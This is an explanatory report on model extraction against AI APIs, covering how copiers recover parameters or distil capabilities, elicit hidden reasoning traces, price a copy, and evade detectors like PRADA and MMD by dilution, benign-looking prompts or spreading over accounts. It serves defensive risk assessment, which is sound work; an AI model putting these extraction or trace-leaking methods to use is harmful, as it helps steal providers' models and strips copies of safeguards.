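# Model extraction as an organisational risk: monitoring, watermarking, threat intelligence and accountability

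## What model extraction is and who is exposed to it

Model extraction means querying an AI model that someone else runs and using its answers without permission to copy the model's behaviour, or part of the model itself. The copy is called a surrogate model. Most commercial models are offered through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers, so someone can start extracting a model with an ordinary account and no inside access.

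A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, billions of them in a large language model, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights stay on the provider's side of the API, but the answers are the product, so they go to every paying customer. Hosting a model behind an API therefore protects the weights but does not remove the risk of extraction, as Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) point out in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*.

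Most extraction relies on distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation is routine, and it is lawful when the teacher's owner agrees. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, treats "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as synonyms. The two mostly overlap, but some attackers calculate a model's weights without training a student.

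Many recent language models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. A student model trained on these traces learns from how the teacher model reached a result as well as from the result, so providers tend to hide the traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attempts to make Google's Gemini models print their full traces, which users normally receive only in summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) treats protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety.

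### The steps of an extraction

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into generating queries, collecting responses and training the surrogate. The copier first decides what the surrogate should be able to do, then assembles prompts that call for those abilities. To build a medical question-answering model, the copier can use medical questions, but general ability requires prompts covering a wide range of subjects and tasks. Each answer costs money, so the copier's budget limits the number of prompts.

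The copier then sends the prompts through the API and stores each one with its answer. If x is a prompt and M(x) is the target model's answer, N requests yield a data set of N pairs (x, M(x)). The copier trains a surrogate M′ to minimise the sum of L(M′(x), M(x)) over those pairs, where L is a loss function that measures how far the surrogate's answer is from the target's. The copier can train a new model from scratch or, with much less effort, continue training a smaller existing one.

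The last step is to compare the copy with the original. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), an early study of extraction from commercial services, measured agreement, which is the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same output. It measured this both on inputs resembling the training data and on inputs drawn evenly from everything the model could accept, because a copy can match on familiar cases and diverge elsewhere. A copy may be right more often than the original and still score badly on agreement, because it fails to reproduce the original's mistakes. The copier usually just wants a good model, but a provider who wants to show that a rival model is a copy will care about shared mistakes.

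### Three aims

Some copiers want the parameters themselves, which is another word for the weights. Tramèr and colleagues showed how little this could take when the model was simple. Their clearest case is logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions such as whether a borrower will default. With d input features, the model has d weights (written w) and one constant β, and it reports the probability

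p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

Rearranging gives w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p)), a linear equation in the unknowns w and β. The big services of the time returned p to high precision along with the yes-or-no answer, so each query gave the copier one equation, and d + 1 independent queries were enough to solve for all d + 1 unknowns. A model with two features can be copied with three queries. Across the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost under ten cents on Google's platform. The number of queries did not depend on how much data the owner had used in training. The team also attacked Amazon's live service, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. With 650 queries, they copied a digit-recognition model in 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tried.

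A second aim is to imitate one function, with or without the exact parameters. The obvious defence against the equation-solving attack was to return only the label (yes or no) and withhold the probability. The copier then has to use many examples to infer where the model switches between labels. Tramèr and colleagues still built copies of several types of model that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. A close match is enough for most purposes, such as when a customer wants to stop paying per query or a spammer wants to test messages against a copy of a filter.

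Parameter recovery has become less prominent with the rise of large language models. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, although Liu and colleagues cite work from 2024 that extracted parts of production language models. Imitating a single function has been easier to apply to language models. In 2020, researchers showed that they could copy services built on BERT, an early Google language model, using only queries. Later work did the same for question answering and medical knowledge.

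By 2026 the concern had moved to a third aim, acquiring a broad capability. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports three campaigns against its Claude models that targeted coding, the use of software tools, and agentic reasoning, meaning the ability to plan and carry out a task over many steps. A joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), adds mathematics, legal work and customer-service dialogue to these targets. A broad capability has no fixed list of inputs and often no single right output, so no set number of queries completes the copy, and a copier can benefit from collecting only some of the responses.

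The teacher can do more than supply answers to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four uses: writing new training data, revealing reasoning traces, cleaning data that the copier already holds, and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning (training by reward). Grading differs from the other uses because a student that learns from the teacher's grades may never receive the teacher's own solution to a problem, so its writing may not resemble the teacher's much.

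Zhao and colleagues also use "extraction" for the recovery of private training examples and of the hidden instructions that companies give their models. Those leaks harm different people and need different defences.

### Theft, permission and the single request

Someone who steals a model's weight files has the original model, ready to run, while someone who copies it from its answers usually ends up with an approximation and has to pay for the training. But copying from answers can succeed without a security breach. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign, which began by July 2026, whose operators manipulated their exchanges with the model to get at its hidden reasoning. They broke no encryption, compromised no database and gained no direct access to stored conversations. According to CNAS, the insider-threat programmes and cybersecurity measures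 that US developers have built around their weights do not cover extraction through a model's answers.

Authorised distillation uses the same technique as extraction and differs only in having the provider's permission. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller versions with downloadable weights. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models. Google Cloud has similar offerings, but Google's terms of service forbid distilling Gemini without permission. A provider therefore needs a record of which accounts have permission, and for what, to distinguish authorised distillation from extraction in its traffic.

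Definitions vary on who counts as a copier. CNAS reserves "adversarial distillation" for copying on behalf of a foreign adversary of the United States or companies under that adversary's jurisdiction. Google Threat Intelligence Group, however, reports extraction attempts by private companies and researchers worldwide. A company that used the CNAS definition to assess its exposure would leave out its domestic competitors.

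A single request rarely shows whether the sender is extracting the model. Anthropic published a prompt similar to ones it had seen in use, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights grounded in real data, with its full reasoning. Any consultancy might send such a prompt, but it became evidence of extraction because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill. According to Liu and colleagues, extraction prompts resemble ordinary ones because they come from encyclopaedia-like text, standard question sets and medical questions, much the same material that honest users bring. The request also doesn't reveal the sender's purpose, since a developer testing a product and someone collecting data to copy the model can send identical words and use the answers differently.

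Attempts to expose a model's hidden reasoning trace are a clearer sign of extraction, and Google says its systems recognised one such campaign in real time. But the instruction Google quotes is only to keep the model's thinking in the user's language. Someone who saw it only once could take it for a request from a user who prefers not to read English.

### Who is exposed, and what each party can see

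CNAS sorts the evidence of extraction into four kinds: the content of prompts and answers, the identity behind an account, the network a request comes from, and the account's behaviour over time. Different organisations hold different parts of this evidence.

The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general models, has the most to lose, because its business depends on being ahead of competitors. It sees nearly all four kinds of evidence for requests that reach its own API, but can see far less elsewhere. When a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. If a copier spreads requests over several hosts, each host sees only some of them.

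A company that sells a specialised model is also exposed, though this claim rests more on expectation than on published incidents. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Hultquist (2026), chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that attacks were concentrated on the frontier laboratories but would probably appear elsewhere as other companies opened their models to customers. Google gives the example of a competitor copying a model tuned for financial analysis to make a derivative product. CNAS adds that specialised developers such as World Labs and Chai Discovery may be targets without adequate defences. The expectation is reasonable because a specialised model does a narrower job than a general one, so a copier can capture much of its value with fewer prompts. If the company runs its own API, it can in principle collect all four kinds of evidence, but its staff may not have time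 to examine them.

An invented company of this kind will serve as a running example. It sells a specialised model by API to 4,000 customer accounts and answers 2 million requests a day, an average of 500 per account. Its answers average 1,000 output tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers bill by the token. The company charges $10 per million output tokens, so an average answer brings in one cent and a day's answers bring in $20,000. The campaign that Google caught in real time involved more than 100,000 prompts, and the invented company handles 100,000 requests in 72 minutes.

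A cloud platform that hosts other companies' models can see prompts, accounts, network origins and behaviour that the developer cannot, across everything it serves. It has less reason than the developer to act on this information, because it profits from offering many models and does not depend on any one of them staying ahead. It may also have promised not to share the evidence, as Amazon has by guaranteeing customers that it does not pass their inputs and outputs to model providers. Part of the platform's exposure is that its contracts with developers can leave unclear who has to stop an extraction campaign.

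Resellers and routing services also make it harder to identify who is using a model. A router such as OpenRouter gives application developers one API for many models and may present its own credentials to the host, which then cannot see who the end user is. The router holds the record linking requests to users but has no obligation to share it. Unauthorised resellers, known as "transfer stations", sell access to people the provider has excluded, and their business depends on concealing who those customers are.

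The fourth exposed party is the business customer whose account or conversations someone else uses for their own purposes. Thieves can steal the customer's API credentials and resell them. Microsoft sued the operators of one such service in December 2024. The service's users were making sexual deepfakes rather than copying a model, but stolen credentials would work equally well for copying one. The customer can check its bill and usage records, where an unexplained rise may be the only sign of the theft it gets. To the provider, the requests seem to come from a customer in good standing.

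A business that buys cheap access to a model from an unofficial reseller risks exposing its data to the reseller. Anthropic found a proxy network that disguised extraction by mixing it with unrelated customers' requests. CNAS notes that proxies which forward requests can in principle read the prompts. A proxy that also keeps the answers has the prompt-response pairs needed to train a student model. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that extraction does not typically put average users at risk, which seems right for people who deal with the provider directly. But a customer of an unofficial proxy has to trust the operator with everything it sends, and the provider has no log in the customer's name for it to check afterwards.

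## Estimating what could be copied and what the loss would be

An exposure estimate sets out what someone could copy from a model, what the copying would cost them and what the provider would lose. A provider needs the estimate before it spends much on monitoring, because a model that nobody would gain from copying needs little protection. To make the estimate, the provider lists every interface to the model, records what each one reveals, identifies the capability worth copying, prices the queries and estimates the loss. Some of the inputs are guesses, and the estimate should mark them for whoever signs it.

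### Listing the interfaces

The provider's list of ways to access the model should start with the main API and also cover the chat application, the cloud platforms that host the model, partners' products that contain it, free trials, and older versions that were never switched off. For each entry, the provider records everything the user receives, including output from optional settings that few customers use.

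Such settings were the weak point in 2024, when Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two commercial language models through ordinary API access. A language model turns a prompt x into a list of h internal numbers, g(x), where h is called the hidden dimension. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary and h columns. It converts the internal numbers into one score per token:

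z = W · g(x).

A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary size, l, is much larger than the hidden dimension, h. In Meta's smallest LLaMA model, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096, so each list of scores has 32,000 entries but is a weighted sum of only 4,096 columns of W. Anyone who collects more than h such lists will find that the extra ones are combinations of the earlier ones, and the point at which this starts reveals h. The same lists also reveal W, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

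Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned complete lists of token scores. But some APIs reported probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and customers could rebuild the lists by combining these two features. The team extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and learned that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They found the hidden dimension of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

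This was a small part of each model. In the LLaMA example, the last layer holds 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million of roughly 7 billion (2%), which is not enough to run a copy. The team told every service it knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The case is now mostly of historical interest, but a provider that still offers token probabilities should record this and check what a customer could learn by combining them with other settings.

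### What each kind of output teaches

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, and the previous section showed how much faster copying went when services added a precise probability. Text carries more than a label because each token is chosen from tens of thousands. Training on text raises the probability q that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote, so the loss at each position is −log q(token written). If the teacher's full probabilities p were available, the loss would be −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose a medical model gives "viral" a 60% probability as the next word and "bacterial" 35%. The text shows only the word that was picked, while the probabilities also show how likely the other word was. Commercial APIs do not generally expose enough of these probabilities to train on them this way, so most copiers work from text.

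Reasoning traces also expose the steps between question and answer. If a model fixes a software bug, its final answer shows which lines changed. The trace may also show which files it identified as possible causes and why it abandoned its first idea, and a student model can imitate each of those steps. OpenAI notes that extracted reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and that those given exact reasoning traces outperformed those given high-level summaries. O'Shei gives no scores, so the size of the difference is unclear.

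Comparing students trained on exact traces with students trained on summaries shows only how much the exact traces add on the tasks tested. It does not show a student's total gain from the teacher, how a student would do with final answers alone, or how close either group came to the teacher. Measuring the total gain would require the student's score before any teaching. A provider therefore cannot tell from this comparison how much harm remains once it summarises its traces.

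Providers commonly hide traces as a defence, but the estimate should record what a determined user can get out of an interface as well as what it is meant to return. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A provider that has never run such a test should assume its hidden traces are at least partly exposed.

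Tool use is harder to hide, because a customer has to see a model's request to search a database or run a program before their software can carry it out. A log of these requests shows the order of the model's steps in a task, which is much of what someone copying agentic skills wants. The text of the requests can also contain pieces of hidden reasoning, and OpenAI now scans the text for them.

Very short outputs can also be valuable to a copier, so the length of an answer is a poor guide to its value. Anthropic found DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, using Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. A grade may take ten tokens, in which case the output for 500,000 grades would cost $50 at $10 per million tokens.

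### Naming the capability worth copying

A copier can start from a model whose weights are free to download and use the extracted answers only to add abilities it lacks. The provider can therefore run the best downloadable models on its own tests to find the tasks that customers pay for but those models do badly.

That gap changes quickly. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, discussed it in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February 2026 report. Claude was then attractive to copy for agentic work because no other model quite matched it, but Lambert expected the advantage to shrink within months. Mathematics was already a poor target because copiers could get the same capability from many models. New releases open the gap again. When Anthropic released a model during a campaign by the Chinese company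 MiniMax, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider should redo this estimate at every release.

### Pricing the copy

Suppose a copier wants 500,000 answers of average length from the invented company, which charges $10 per million output tokens. The answers would total 500 million output tokens and cost $5,000. They would make up a quarter of one day's traffic, or under 1% of traffic if the copier spread the requests over a month.

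The copier has other bills to pay. The table below adds them, using assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 500,000 answers of 1,000 tokens at $10 per million | $5,000 |
| Input tokens | 500,000 prompts of 500 tokens at $2 per million | $500 |
| Rejected answers | One discarded for each one kept | $5,500 |
| Training | Ten attempts at 440 chip-hours each, $3 per hour | $13,200 |
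| Staff | Two engineers for three months at $20,000 a month each | $120,000 |
| Total | | $144,200 |

The training figure uses the common rule of thumb that training takes about six calculations per weight per token. Training a 70-billion-weight model on three passes through the 500 million tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.5 billion calculations, or 6.3 × 10²⁰. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would finish in about 440 hours. The table allows for ten attempts because most first attempts at a copy give disappointing results.

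Suppose the invented company spent $3 million developing its model. The $5,000 in output charges is one six-hundredth of that, but the full cost of the copy is closer to one-twentieth. The larger fraction is the one to report because it includes work the copier cannot avoid. It is also fairly stable. If the copier used ten times as much data, and query and training costs also rose tenfold, the total would be about $362,000, still only 12% of the development cost.

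For frontier models the sums are larger, but the tokens cost a smaller proportion of what the training run does. Lambert estimates that the campaigns Anthropic reported in February produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At the invented company's rate, those tokens would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. CNAS puts a frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the cost will pass $1 billion by 2027. The two figures are not directly comparable, because someone who buys the tokens still has to build a model capable of learning from them.

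### How good the copy would be

A poor copy does the provider little damage, even if it was cheap to make. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the rapid advances of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It supported this with counts of exchanges and accounts, which measure the effort put into extraction but not how much the resulting models improved.

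Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports an April 2026 memo in which Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the campaigns let foreign actors release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. This is a weaker claim than saying that they do match. Kratsios also called distillation a "fragile" foundation and argued that companies relying on it should have little confidence in their models as detection improves. That may be true of their next model, but a finished copy keeps working after its maker loses access to the original.

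Lambert is more sceptical about the overall effect and calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A laboratory with no training process of its own for a skill can improve a great deal by collecting answers from the leading model. Elsewhere the gain may be slight, and answers from a badly matched teacher model sometimes make the student model worse. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would barely affect its next model. The much larger collections by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training, but Lambert did not consider them crucial to Chinese laboratories' capabilities.

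CNAS interprets the same numbers differently, comparing the extracted tokens with the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model on worked examples. It says that the extracted total, even divided among the three companies, would be larger "by orders of magnitude". But the companies' shares were very unequal. At Lambert's rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to between 130 and 325 billion tokens, or 20 to 50 times the R1 figure, while DeepSeek's come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion, which is less than R1 used. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that MiniMax gained something substantial, but almost no evidence that DeepSeek did.

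They also differ over reinforcement learning, which now takes up much of the effort in training the best models. Lambert points out that a student has to generate its own attempts during reinforcement learning and can't use another model's answers instead, so the copier still bears most of the computing cost. But the teacher can still grade the attempts, as DeepSeek had Claude do. CNAS expects this use to matter most on tasks where success is hard to judge, such as converting a large program to another programming language.

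The rest of CNAS's case is indirect. It argues that well-funded companies would not keep paying for distillation if it brought them nothing, and quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, on Chinese AI companies' "reliance on shortcuts". It also cites limited measurements by Epoch AI, which found that distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on particular benchmarks. CNAS admits that nobody outside these companies can measure the total contribution. They would have to train the same model with and without the extracted data, and they have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. This could be because the companies copied the skills that are easiest to extract, or because they chose to spend limited resources on commercially useful skills.

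The measured results therefore support only the narrow claim that a student can improve meaningfully on a specific skill by learning from a better teacher. How much of any rival's overall progress came from extraction is still a matter of judgement, though Lambert's more modest reading fits the public numbers better. A company with a specialised model should still assume in its estimate that a competent copier would close most of the gap on the main task. The skill it sells is probably one for which a newcomer has no training process of its own, and Lambert expects the largest gains on such skills.

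### Estimating the loss

A company still has its model after someone copies it, so the loss to estimate is future income, not development cost. Counting only the customers who leave can miss the larger part of that loss, because the company may also cut prices to keep customers. The invented company takes in $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. Suppose it keeps 60 cents of each dollar after paying to run the model. If a copy draws away a tenth of its sales, it loses $730,000 in revenue and $438,000 in margin over a year. If it instead keeps every customer by cutting prices 20%, it loses $1.46 million, all of it margin, because running the model costs as much as before.

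The company then has to multiply the loss by the chance that it happens. At one in five per year, the expected annual loss is between about $88,000 and $292,000. The one in five is a guess, because published incidents mostly concern frontier laboratories and give no rate that a specialised company could use. The estimate should therefore show the result for several probabilities. It also needs a time limit, because a copy of this year's model takes fewer sales once the company has released a better one.

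### Harms beyond lost sales

Providers and governments also say that copies lose the original's safeguards. In February Anthropic called copies "unlikely to retain" protections against uses such as developing bioweapons. In October its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that companies had released distilled models without proportionally robust safeguards. It gives the example of the Chinese developer Zhipu, which Anthropic says distilled cyber capabilities from leading US models. These releases do not show that copying caused the weak safeguards, because a company that cares little about safeguards may release a weakly protected model whether or not it copied anything.

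A copy will probably still lose some of the original's protection against misuse. Commercial models are protected partly by filters on their answers and by staff who watch for abuse, and a copier can't reproduce either by collecting answers. The rest of the protection is the model's own tendency to refuse certain requests. A copier who asks only programming questions will collect few refusals and will probably discard those. The copier can also train the copy to behave differently on purpose. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to write censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions. To measure how much protection survives, a tester could put the same harmful requests to the original, the copy and the model that the copier started from. Testing the starting model helps show whether the copy's protection is weak only because the starting model's was.

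A copy might also help an attacker study the original's weaknesses, since they can experiment on it as often as they like without the provider seeing. Carlini and colleagues suggest, but do not demonstrate, that recovering even one layer might help later attacks. The risk is most concrete for models that act as filters, such as fraud detectors, where a customer's security depends on outsiders not knowing what gets through. A provider can test for this risk by copying its own model, finding inputs that fool the copy, and counting how many also fool the original.

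The third concern is private data, for which there is at least a technical demonstration. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes a weakness in how providers protected hidden reasoning, which could expose secrets and personal details from AI agents' logs. This would harm the people whose data is in the logs, even if nobody trains a surrogate. Ordinary extraction carries less of this risk, because a copier who queries from its own accounts mostly gets back data it supplied itself. However, a model trained on confidential records may repeat some of them in its answers. If the invented company trained on its customers' documents, it should list this possible leak separately from lost sales, since much of the harm would fall on the customers.

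## Detecting extraction in a stream of requests

Once a provider knows which capability a copier would want, it can monitor its traffic for attempts to copy that capability. Extraction requests look too much like ordinary ones for the provider to catch them with the simplest monitor, which scores each request separately and flags the suspicious ones. Liu and colleagues scored individual requests with two established methods for spotting unusual text. They measured how often each method gave a random extraction request a higher score than a random benign one, from a customer who is not extracting the model. Guessing would achieve 50%. The DATE method achieved 49.5%, and a method that uses Mahalanobis distance achieved 70.1%.

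The volume of traffic makes the problem worse. At the invented company, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of benign requests would produce 20,000 false alarms a day.

Monitors compare groups of requests with past benign traffic. Someone copying a model has to send many requests and chooses them to train the student model, so as a group they may cover a different mix of subjects and phrasing from customers' usual requests. The comparison also doesn't require examples of extraction, which most providers lack.

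### PRADA and the bell curve

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) described an early monitor of this kind, which tracked each customer's requests to an image classifier. For each new image, PRADA measured the distance to the most similar earlier image in the same class. Juuti and colleagues expected an ordinary customer's distances to form roughly a bell curve. The extraction attacks of the time started with a few real or random images and calculated the rest, often in fixed steps, so many distances were almost equal and the curve had spikes. Once PRADA had more than 100 distances, it applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how well a set of numbers fits a bell curve, and raised an alarm if the fit was poor.

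On a model that read handwritten digits, PRADA caught all three attacks without a false alarm. It caught two within 140 requests and the third, a slower attack, after 5,560. It was less effective on a model that recognised traffic signs, where the most sensitive setting that avoided false alarms missed one attack. A more sensitive setting caught that attack, but raised many false alarms when a simulated benign customer sent successive photographs of the same sign, as a self-driving car might.

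*D-ADD* (2025) points out that the bell-curve assumption suits attacks that mix real images with synthesised ones. Someone copying a language model can send natural text throughout, which removes the contrast that PRADA relies on. When Liu and colleagues ran the original version of PRADA on text, it flagged 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of extraction streams, so its alarms did not help distinguish between them.

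### Comparing a window with benign traffic

Liu and colleagues propose a detector that measures how far a window of 1,500 requests, taken as a group, differs from past benign requests. It makes no assumption about the shape of benign traffic. The window can hold requests from one account, requests from several accounts or all requests that arrive in a short interval.

A small language model called an encoder first turns each request into a vector, a list of 384 numbers, placing requests with similar meanings close together. The detector then compares the window's vectors, X, with the vectors of an equally large benign reference window, Y, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

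MMD²(X, Y) = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here k measures the similarity of two vectors. The first average covers all pairs of different requests within the new window, the second covers pairs within the reference window, and the third pairs each new request with each reference request. The similarity measure is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the vectors. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ controls how fast it falls. Liu and colleagues set σ from the median distance between benign requests, then averaged the results for half, one, two and four times that value so that no single choice decided the outcome.

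If both windows contain the same mix of requests, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. If the new window instead concentrates on one medical speciality, the averages might be 0.40 within the new window, 0.30 within the reference window and 0.28 between the two, which gives an MMD² of 0.40 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.14.

The window's final score is its average MMD² against 20 benign reference windows. To set the alarm threshold, the provider computes MMD² for 1,000 pairs of benign windows and takes the value that 95% of the results fall below. With a single reference window, the false-positive rate (the share of benign windows wrongly flagged) was 5.3%, close to the 5% expected from this threshold. Averaging over 20 reference windows lowered the rate to 0.3% because it evens out chance differences between them.

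The formula also shows why diluted extraction is hard to find. If a fraction ρ of the window is extraction and the rest is typical benign traffic, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for pure extraction. A 10% share leaves one-hundredth of the signal, and a 5% share leaves one four-hundredth. Chance variation in the score is roughly inversely proportional to the window size, so if a copier halves the share, the provider needs a window about four times as large.

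### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs of request collections. Each pair had one collection of requests from an extraction method and one of normal requests for the kind of model that method targeted. They tested each pair with three random seeds, using 50 windows of each type per seed. They also adapted six other methods to the same encoder and windows, again setting thresholds from benign data alone. The table gives the average percentage of windows each method flagged.

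| Method | What it measures | Benign windows | 5% extraction | 10% extraction | Pure extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Difference from benign windows | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
| PRADA | Spacing between similar requests | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 77.8 |
| DATE | Unusual wording | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 99.3 |
| SEAT | Share of very similar pairs | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the centre of benign traffic | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
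| Pseudo-class energy | Distance from clusters of benign traffic | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| CAP | How widely the requests spread | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 95.4 |

The averages do not show how widely detection rates varied between pairs. At a 10% share, MMD detected at least 99% of windows in twelve of the pairs, but 61% and 51% in the other two. In those two pairs, the copier used encyclopaedia text against a question-answering model whose ordinary customers also ask about encyclopaedic subjects. At a 5% share, MMD detected 4% of windows in the same two pairs.

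A copier can also choose requests that look more like benign traffic. In one test, this reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the accuracy of the resulting surrogate from 76% to 67%.

The false-positive rate is less certain than it looks in the table, because it is based on about 6 flagged windows out of 2,100. All 2,100 were sampled at random from the same collections as the reference windows, so the test could not measure the rate when customers change their habits. In thirteen of the fourteen pairs, the benign requests came from standard research data sets, such as film reviews and news items, rather than the logs of a working service.

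*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on weeks of real ChatGPT conversations. The threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms, but the actual rate was 11.6%. MMD caught 60% of simulated campaigns that asked generated mathematics questions and 32% of those that asked for code, but only 1% of those that used a broad set of instructions. The simulated accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each window, a far larger share than a provider should expect.

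A benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, supports the same conclusion. MMD flagged every batch of requests that an extraction program had generated from templates and follow-up questions, but none of the extraction batches sampled from a pool of ordinary user prompts and public test questions. Each batch held only 50 requests, but batch size probably does not explain the misses, because the attack batches were pure extraction. By the ρ² rule, 50 pure requests should stand out more than a 10% share of 1,500. The benchmark used only four benign batches to measure false positives, which is too few for a reliable estimate of the false-positive rate.

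MMD therefore detects requests that differ from customers' usual ones, whatever their purpose. If a company's model is specialised, MMD will flag someone using it to collect general knowledge but is likely to miss someone extracting the speciality, because they will ask much the same questions as customers do.

### How many alarms to expect

The invented company's 2 million daily requests fill about 1,333 windows of 1,500 requests each. It would get about 4 false alarms a day at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and about 97 at PRADA's 7.3%. If an analyst needs half an hour for each alarm, 4 alarms would take two hours a day and 97 would take 49 hours, or six full-time analysts.

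The proportion of alarms that are real also depends on how common extraction is. If π is the share of windows that contain extraction, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one window in 1,000 contains 10% extraction traffic and the rest contain none. MMD flags 93.7% of the windows with extraction and 0.3% of those without, so about one alarm in four is real. PRADA flags 25.4% and 7.3%, so only about one alarm in 290 is real. A team that has to investigate hundreds of false alarms for each real one will probably stop investigating properly.

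How the company fills its windows matters as much as the choice of detector. The copier in the exposure estimate wants 500,000 answers over a month, or about 16,700 requests a day, which is 0.8% of traffic. If the company fills windows in order of arrival, each covers about 65 seconds of everyone's requests, and the copier's share is far too small to notice. If it fills a separate window for each account and the copier uses only one account, the copier fills 11 windows a day with nothing but extraction requests. The company would then get about 11 real alarms for every 4 false ones. The total number of windows stays about the same, because each request still goes into one window. A copier can avoid this by splitting the campaign over many accounts, which the company would need other methods to detect.

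The company can also adjust the threshold. In a test on five of the pairs, Liu and colleagues lowered it from the 95th to the 90th percentile of benign comparisons. Detection at a 5% share rose from 74% to 84%. False positives rose from zero to 1.6%, which would mean 21 false alarms a day at the invented company. Someone with authority over both the analysts' time and the risk of copying has to be accountable for the choice of threshold.

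These figures assume the published rates hold on the company's own traffic. If the false-alarm rate were the 11.6% that Khilar measured, the company would get about 155 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Khilar's windows each covered a week, so that rate may not apply here, but the 0.3% rate may not either. The company should run the detector for several weeks without acting on its alarms and count them before deciding how many analysts it needs.

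### What an analyst does with an alarm

An alarm identifies a window of 1,500 requests but not which requests triggered the alarm. To find the likely ones, the analyst can take each request's average similarity to the rest of the window and subtract its average similarity to the benign reference. The requests with the highest scores did most to make the window unusual. Grouping them by account shows whether they come from one customer, a few or many.

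The analyst should next look for an innocent explanation. A new customer may have arrived that morning, or the company may have released a feature that changed what everyone asks. Customers who test the model before buying are especially easy to mistake for copiers, because they send large sets of standard questions. Khilar simulated customers running a mathematics test from three or ten accounts. These simulated customers set off one of Khilar's detectors in about 80% of weeks, as often as a distillation campaign did. The company can reduce these false alarms by asking customers to register large evaluations in advance. The analyst should also check which accounts have permission to distil the model.

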